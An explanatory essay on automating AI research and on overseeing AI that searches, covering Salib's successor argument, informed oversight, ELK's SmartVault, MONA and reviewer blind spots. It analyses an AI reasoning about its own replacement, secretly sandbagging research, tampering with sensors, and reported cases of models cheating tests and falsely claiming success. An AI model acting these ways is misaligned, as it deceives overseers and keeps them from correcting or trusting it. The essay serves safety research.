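An AI that does AI research needs compute both to think and to test its ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on final training runs and the rest on experiments. A more capable AI might choose better experiments, but it would still have to wait for them to finish. If it runs more copies of itself on the same chips, it leaves less compute for those experiments. Nobody knows how far good ideas can replace experiments. One study tried to measure this from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but its results were inconclusive.

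Partial automation can produce a spurt of progress that soon ends. Suppose training requires two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, the total would only halve. Similarly, AlphaEvolve sped up one operation in Gemini's training but saved little time overall.

Some algorithms may also be useful only with more compute. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which

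capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency, T is training compute and min takes the smaller of the two. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further achieves nothing until T grows as well. There is evidence that past improvements in algorithms did favour large training runs. This may be a fact about algorithms in general. But researchers may also have found such algorithms because they expected compute to keep growing, in which case they might find others if it stopped.

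Better AI can also earn money for the company that runs it, which the company can use to buy more compute. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine this economic loop with the technological one. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead within six years to a mathematical singularity, where growth becomes infinite. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation of the remaining tasks advances quickly enough. The simulation shows how modest automation outside software could matter, but the date depends on its assumptions. It also doesn't show whether people will allow new data centres to be built. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

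### Whether an AI would build its successor

All these calculations assume that a capable AI will work on its successor. Yudkowsky's argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to improve itself supports this assumption. The law professor Peter Salib argues the opposite. People fear building an AI more capable than themselves because they don't know how to make sure it shares their aims, and an AI that could improve itself would face the same problem. Its successor might have different goals and enough power to override it, so an AI that cared about its own goals might decline to build one.

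The argument can be put as a simple calculation. Let p be the probability that the successor shares the AI's goals. Let S be how fully the AI expects to achieve those goals if it does, and let N be how fully it expects to achieve them without a successor. If a successor with different goals would achieve none of them, building one is worthwhile only if

p × S > N

An AI that expects to get 80% of what it wants by itself, and 90% with a loyal successor, should build the successor only if it is at least 89% sure the successor will be loyal. If it expects to get only 20% by itself, it needs to be only 22% sure.

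This makes Salib's argument plausible for an AI in a secure position, but few AI systems are in one. Developers replace their models every few months whether or not the models agree, so N may be close to zero. An AI that expects to be replaced could do better by helping to build its successor, even at poor odds, especially if it could influence the successor's goals. Competition has a similar effect, because an AI that holds back from building a successor when a rival doesn't may face a more powerful system that it had no part in designing.

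Many improvements, such as faster chips, better tools and more efficient code, also carry little of this risk because they needn't change an AI's goals. An AI that understood its own workings might be able to check a successor better than people can check an AI. Salib's argument applies most strongly to new training runs, which can change goals in ways nobody intended.

It also applies only to an AI that has goals of its own and cares about the long-term future. The text predictor in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* has no such goals, so it would design a successor as readily as it would speed up a warehouse program. An AI with a reason to decline might refuse openly or do the research slightly badly, which its developers could easily mistake for poor judgement about which experiments to run.

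## How search by the AI makes oversight harder, and what helps

Developers could mistake deliberately poor research for bad judgement because they see the results without knowing everything the AI learned while producing them. They would lack this information even if the AI had no goals of its own. For example, an AI that has timed ten thousand stock programs for a warehouse has information about the fastest one that the warehouse's engineer lacks, such as which changes made it fast and which orders nearly made it fail.

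Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), calls closing this gap *informed oversight*. The overseer has to find out everything the agent knows about how good its proposed action is. The agent "knows" a fact in this sense if its computation uses that fact, even if the agent couldn't put it into words.

### How an overseer falls behind

Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work, describes the problem with two agents. Agent A produces an output *y*, and an overseer B gives it a reward B(y). B cares about the output's true value, U(y), and wants A to do its best to make that value high. Rewards achieve this if A can't predict the errors in B's scores. In symbols, for every output A might choose,

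E_A[B(y) − U(y)] = 0

where E_A is the average given everything A knows. Suppose B gives two stock programs 8 out of 10 each, but A knows from its trials that one deserves 8 and the other 2. The reward then gives A no reason to choose the better program. If B slightly prefers the look of the worse one, A has a reason to choose that.

B can be smarter than A and still have this problem, because A may have thoughts while choosing *y* that B never has. B may even start out knowing everything A knows and fall behind as A works. Arbital's example is a Sudoku puzzle, which must have many solutions for the example to work. A solves the whole puzzle but hands over only part of its solution. B is the better solver and can easily find solutions, but most of them don't match A's part, so B can't tell whether that part belongs to any full solution. If A hands over the complete grid, B can check it in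 a minute.

A harder case uses a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. SHA-256, for example, turns any input into a string of 256 binary digits that looks random. Suppose B wants a string that a one-way function O produces from an input starting with three ones. A picks the rest of the input, x, and calculates O(111x). B can't tell from the string alone that it is correct, but if A also supplies x, B can check the answer by applying O once.

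Now suppose B wants a string that doesn't come from such an input for any 100-digit x. At most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings have this flaw, or about one in 10⁴⁷, so a string that A picks at random is almost certainly fine. But if A started from a 100-digit x, its string has the flaw. B can easily check that the string has 256 digits, but to find the flaw it might have to try 2¹⁰⁰ values of x, and being smarter than A doesn't shorten that search. B can't rely on flawed strings being rare either, because that makes a flaw unlikely only if A picked the string at random.

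Asking A to explain itself no longer solves the problem. A commenter on Arbital's entry points out that a flawed string has a short proof of its flaw, namely x, but a sound string has no short proof that it is sound. An honest A can only report that it picked the string at random, which a dishonest A can also report. The commenter therefore asks how an overseer could draw out the arguments *against* an output. If A also chooses the output, rewarding it for informative arguments will lead it to favour outputs about which there is a lot to reveal.

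Practical jobs usually combine requirements that are easy to check with others that are hard to check. The engineer can easily check that the new stock program matches last night's orders correctly, but not that it will handle every future combination of orders without failing.

### When the overseer runs the search

In a discussion of informed oversight, a reader asked Christiano why the overseer couldn't consider how much it would approve of an action if it had thought of the action itself. The reader argued that the overseer would sometimes approve something with bad consequences, but that this would also happen if it made all the decisions. Christiano replied that people who make a sophisticated decision themselves normally understand why it works, unless they found it by luck or by running a very powerful search. He added that "really powerful searches are scary for the same reason",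 which implies that such a search is dangerous even when the overseer runs it.

The reader then gave an example with no AI in it. Someone with an imperfect detector of network attacks tries many ways of protecting a network, and one of them happens to make the detector miss attacks. Suppose the warehouse's engineer tries 1,000 settings, of which 10 stop attacks and 30 only stop the detector from noticing them. The detector stays quiet for all 40, so three-quarters of the settings that seem to work don't stop attacks. She can be misled this way without intending it, because she is selecting on the detector's reading instead of on safety. If she relies on what has seemed to work before, she will use more settings like these.

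It is hard for an overseer to refuse everything it doesn't understand, since every action has some consequences that it understands and others that it doesn't. Refusing would also limit what the AI can do. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano imagines an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an inscrutable argument about physics. People can approve the design and see whether it has good consequences, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do. A developer who always refuses may also lose to a developer who accepts such proposals.

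Christiano proposed a standard, *ascription universality*, for how well informed an overseer must be. There may be many reasonable ways to describe what a computation C, such as a neural network, believes. For instance, describing a chess program as trying to win ascribes different beliefs to it than describing it as trying to play like a person. An overseer built for C meets the standard if we would trust its beliefs over C's under every reasonable description. If such an overseer expects a delivery to take three days and C expects seven, we should expect about three, whatever else we learn about them. A method is universal if it can build such an overseer for any C, though the overseer may need somewhat more computing power than C.

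The overseer can do this without reconstructing how C works. Linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, finds the best line much faster than a person could by hand, but Christiano thinks it probably contains no knowledge that the person lacks. The overseer may also rely on an intuition because it has worked before. The overseer has to do more if the intuition depends on further facts that nobody can check, or if whatever produces the correct answers does so to earn trust that it will later exploit.

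A large enough search may still find some computation that fools the overseer. Christiano responds by treating the whole process, including the selection, as C. In the warehouse example, the engineer then has to understand the winning program and also know what the ten thousand trials revealed. Christiano thought that none of the practical overseers he considered would meet the standard without additional mechanisms, so universality is a research goal and not yet a method.

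### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the gap with an imaginary AI that controls the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The AI contains a predictor, which takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. People rate predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI searches for actions that lead to a highly rated video.

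Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge only the predicted video. Some sequences replace the diamond with a fake or interfere with the camera, and their videos look just as good as if the diamond were safe. The search selects on people's ratings, so it can't separate these sequences from the good ones. But the predictor must have accounted for the interference somewhere, or it couldn't have predicted correctly what the camera would show. The information people need is therefore inside the system, but nobody has reliably extracted it.

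Extra cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues recommend having many independent sensors. But complicated enough plans may defeat any set of sensors, and they think it is dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from the AI guarding it. They would prefer to add a *reporter* to the predictor and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People could train the reporter on simple situations where they know the right answer, in the hope that it will also answer truthfully in complicated ones.

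This hope may fail because two reporters would do equally well in training. One translates what the predictor knows into plain language, and the other predicts what a person who saw the video would believe. They give different answers only when the video misleads people, and in those situations people can't supply correct answers for training. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses proposals to tell them apart by testing whether a reporter is also useful for predicting people in other tasks. It notes that training could produce a version of the second reporter that isn't useful for those tasks, so the test wouldn't detect it.

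These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a training strategy if they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails, however unlikely. Their counterexamples therefore show that nobody can guarantee an honest reporter, but not that an ordinary reporter would usually mislead people. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a later plan to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights instead of from samples of its output. The plan optionally includes a tool for telling whether an output looks good "for the right reasons".

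### Records too long to read

The people who rate the SmartVault's videos never see the reasons for its actions. In other cases the reasons are recorded, but nobody has time to read them. If the warehouse AI logs all ten thousand trials and each entry takes a minute to read, the engineer needs 167 hours, or about four working weeks, to review a job that the AI may have finished overnight.

She could read 100 entries chosen at random. If the AI made a careless change to the tests in 1% of its trials, she has about a 64% chance of finding at least one such change. But a random sample mostly shows her typical trials, and the warehouse will install only the winner, which the search selected because it was not typical. She should therefore also read everything that led to the winner. That is a small part of the log if each trial was independent, but it may be most of the log if each trial built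 on earlier ones.

Software can help people review agent transcripts. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* describes Docent, a tool that the AI research lab Transluce is building. A user gives it a large number of transcripts and an informal description of a behaviour, such as flattering the user. Docent turns the description into a detailed procedure for deciding whether a transcript contains the behaviour. Experts can check this procedure, which is much shorter than the transcripts. The reviewer still needs some idea of what to look for, so Docent is more useful for counting known problems than for finding unfamiliar ones.

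### Selection favours the errors a reviewer misses

An overseer with plenty of time and a complete record may still face errors that selection has made hard to see. Suppose an AI's research reports contain 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and a reviewer catches 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Suppose also that training then removes exactly the errors that the reviewer caught, and that the process repeats:

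| Round of review | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Share of errors the reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 82% |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 18% |

The AI's work has improved from 100 errors to 9. But the reviewer now catches fewer than one error in five, although she is just as careful as before. If she judges the work by how many errors she finds, she will see a fall from 82 to fewer than 2 and think the work is much better than it is.

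*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, applies this argument to AI safety research. It considers a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research needed to show that the next generation of agents is safe. The paper argues that this plan could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong, even if the agents are honest in the sense that none is pursuing a hidden aim.

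The argument depends on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Judging whether an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed model tells us much about a large one is such a task, unlike checking whether a program runs. Developers can't test a powerful AI by letting it act freely and seeing whether it causes a disaster, so they have to rely on indirect measures and judge what they imply.

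People make mistakes on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why an AI's mistakes may be harder to find. Training on human approval leaves in place the errors that people don't notice. Agents also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. An agent's argument may use concepts that no reviewer can follow, and agents can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.

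Agents that share weights and training data are also likely to make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next model is safe, but all depend on the same assumption. Suppose the model is initially as likely to be unsafe as safe, and each paper halves the odds that it is unsafe. If the papers are independent, the probability that it is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. If there is still a 10% chance that the shared assumption is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence, the probability is about 5%, or 50 times higher. An assessment that treated the papers as independent would therefore be far too confident, even if none of them contained errors.

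Bowkis and colleagues argue mainly from principle, without measuring how many errors reviewers miss. They report that current models mislead people more on harder tasks. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claims success in 29% of samples. People often catch errors like these quite easily today, so the figures show that models take shortcuts but not that reviewers miss them. Peer review also favours human research that reviewers are likely to approve, though this selection is weaker. The argument is most convincing for questions that nobody can settle later by experiment, because on other questions people tend to discover mistakes when they build on the work.

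Whether a reviewer notices cheating can greatly change a measurement. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time) at either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR knew about the cheating, but a reviewer who missed it could have credited the model with a time horizon more than 20 times as long. In August, METR reported that agents in another company's evaluation seemed to focus mainly on how its scorer worked.

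### Results that anyone can check

An overseer who has an independent check on the AI's answer, as Lean provides for proofs, doesn't need to know what the AI knows. The overseer can often get one by asking for more than the answer, as B does by asking for x or for the complete Sudoku grid. The warehouse engineer could ask for a program and a proof that it always gives the same matches as the old one.

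Such proofs take extra work and cover only the property someone wrote down. A program could be provably correct and still be impossible for her staff to maintain. According to Bowkis and colleagues, even work that seems easy to check involves judgement calls. An agent that tests another model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it finds.

If no proof is possible, a second AI can look for faults. One way to do this is debate, in which two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right and a person judges only one point on which the answer depends. But the person may misjudge that point, and Bowkis and colleagues add that existing debate methods don't handle evidence with correlated errors, as in the example of the ten papers.

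Checking also takes compute. Suppose a thorough overseer uses 10 times as much compute per answer as the AI it oversees. Checking every answer then multiplies the total compute by 11, but checking one in ten only doubles it. Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown might be a small drawback compared with giving up reinforcement learning altogether. Occasional checks are often enough in training, because the model learns something about similar cases from each one. They are less reassuring at run time, because the answer that matters may go unchecked.

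### Approving steps instead of outcomes

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step for the rewards that follow from it. MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) removes that credit. During training, an overseer judges whether each step is a good idea, given its likely consequences, and later rewards don't affect how strongly training reinforces the step.

Suppose the warehouse AI first writes tests for the new stock program and then writes the program, which the tests will score. It can write thorough tests or lax ones. With invented scores, the first step earns the following credit under each method:

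| | Overseer's approval of the tests | Program's later score | Credit in ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 7 | 6 | 13 | 7 |
| Lax tests | 6 | 10 | 16 | 6 |

Ordinary training favours lax tests because they make the second step look more successful, whereas MONA favours thorough ones. If the overseer couldn't tell the two sets of tests apart and gave each a 7, MONA would favour neither, while ordinary training would favour the lax tests even more strongly. David Lindner, who helped develop MONA, says on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2025) that if the overseer doesn't understand how a plan would raise later rewards, then by default MONA training doesn't encourage the plan.

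Lindner also explains that, under MONA, the AI can still have an incentive to win approval by bad means within a single step. If timing ten thousand programs and submitting the fastest counts as one step, the AI still has a reason to submit whichever program the overseer will rate most highly, even if it has a flaw that she won't notice. Shorter steps leave less room for this, but they require more approvals. A job of 500 actions needs 10 approvals if each step is 50 actions long, and 100 if each is 5.

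MONA gives up some capability, because training can reward only what the overseer can recognise as promising. If a strange warehouse layout turns out to work very well after a month, ordinary training can reward the AI for that success, while MONA rewards it only if the overseer thought the layout was a good idea at the start. This is less strict than rejecting everything the overseer doesn't understand, because she can approve a step without following every detail, as long as she sees a reason for it in advance.

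### Readable reasoning, logs and budgets

An overseer who can read the AI's reasoning may learn what the AI learned. Bowkis and colleagues note that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch because the models write down what they intend to do. Developers who keep opaque serial depth low for this reason have to give up designs that reason at length in activations, even if they turn out to be cheaper or more capable. According to Arbital, the overseer also needs to understand something about how the agent thinks, so a method that works for one design may not work for the next.

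Reading an AI's chain of thought is most useful when it contains the actual reasons for the AI's choice. If the AI chose a program because it was the fastest of ten thousand, an accurate chain of thought will contain only that reason. A log of the search is then more useful than an explanation. It can record how many candidates the AI tried, how it scored them and whether it changed the tests along the way. The engineer can retest the leading programs to see whether the winner was much faster than the others. A large lead is worth investigating because it could come from a real discovery or a flaw in the timing test.

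A log takes up storage and time to read, and it covers only visible search. It is more trustworthy if the software around the model records it automatically, because a record written by the AI is another output that the overseer has to check.

A compute budget limits the search directly. In best-of-n sampling, capping the number of candidates also caps how much more likely any rare flaw can become, much as a quantiliser does. With perfect scoring and normally distributed values, cutting a search from 10,000 candidates to 100 lowers the winner's average value from 3.85 standard deviations above the mean to 2.51. The engineer might accept this noticeable loss only where she distrusts her tests.

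Budgets limit search much less precisely outside simple sampling. If each round of a search improves on the last, 100 trials may achieve more than 10,000 independent ones. An AI can also run many separate searches, each within the limit. A limit set in money or processor time also becomes looser as models improve. If the cost of a given result falls fivefold in a year, which is the low end of Epoch AI's estimate, a budget that pays for 100 attempts today will pay for 500 of the same quality next year. A developer would have to keep lowering the limit to hold the amount of search constant.

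### Visible search compared with trained-in skill

Despite these difficulties, there is a good argument against making AI systems search less and rely more on what they learned in training. If an AI achieves the same results without searching, the ability has to be in its weights, which people find much harder to read than logs. When the AI searches visibly, the engineer can inspect the candidates, replace the grader and run the search again. A later model that has learned from a million such searches may write the winning program immediately, leaving her only the program to examine.

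An agent can also know more than its overseer without doing any search itself. Training gives it intuitions about patterns in an enormous amount of data, and Christiano saw no guarantee that an overseer who looked at the same data would learn as much. Training is also a very large selection process that creates much of the pressure towards errors that reviewers miss, so limiting search at run time does not remove that pressure.

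The reader who questioned Christiano's proposal raised a difficult version of this problem in a related discussion. An agent might think about an unrelated subject in a way that happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's evaluation. It isn't trying to deceive anyone. It thinks this way only because training rewarded the habit, so an overseer who searched its reasoning for a plan to cheat would find none.

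Another participant replied that training changes a model gradually, so overseers can examine copies saved along the way and retrain from just before a flaw appeared. If every copy after a certain point has the flaw, they can test the middle copy, discard half of the range and repeat, which takes about 10 tests for 1,000 copies. Trained-in skill therefore leaves a kind of record too. The reader doubted that future training methods would always be so gradual. The participant agreed that it was an open question how an overseer would recognise the flaw.

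One advantage of trained-in skill is that it stays the same between testing and use. If a fixed model mishandles 1% of ordinary orders, a test on 1,000 typical orders will reveal about ten failures before anyone relies on it. A search at run time, by contrast, produces something new for each problem after testing is over. The advantage of trained-in skill disappears when the model meets cases unlike those in the test, and it doesn't extend to a learned skill at searching, because the search results change with every problem.

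Visible search is therefore easier to oversee when there is a good independent check, as there is for the stock program. It has less of an advantage in choosing a strategy for the whole warehouse company, because the grader is unreliable. Even with a log of ten thousand scored strategies, the directors have little reason to trust the top one, and they may do better with a familiar strategy whose results in other companies they can look up. Hidden search has the drawbacks of both approaches, since it can produce something new for every problem and leaves no log.

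Distillation can also turn a search that people could oversee into a skill that they can't. The new model's training data may leave out the candidates that the search rejected and the tests it used. Developers could keep logs of both and record which searches contributed to each model. If the new model later recommended an odd stock program, the engineer could look for the searches that led to this.
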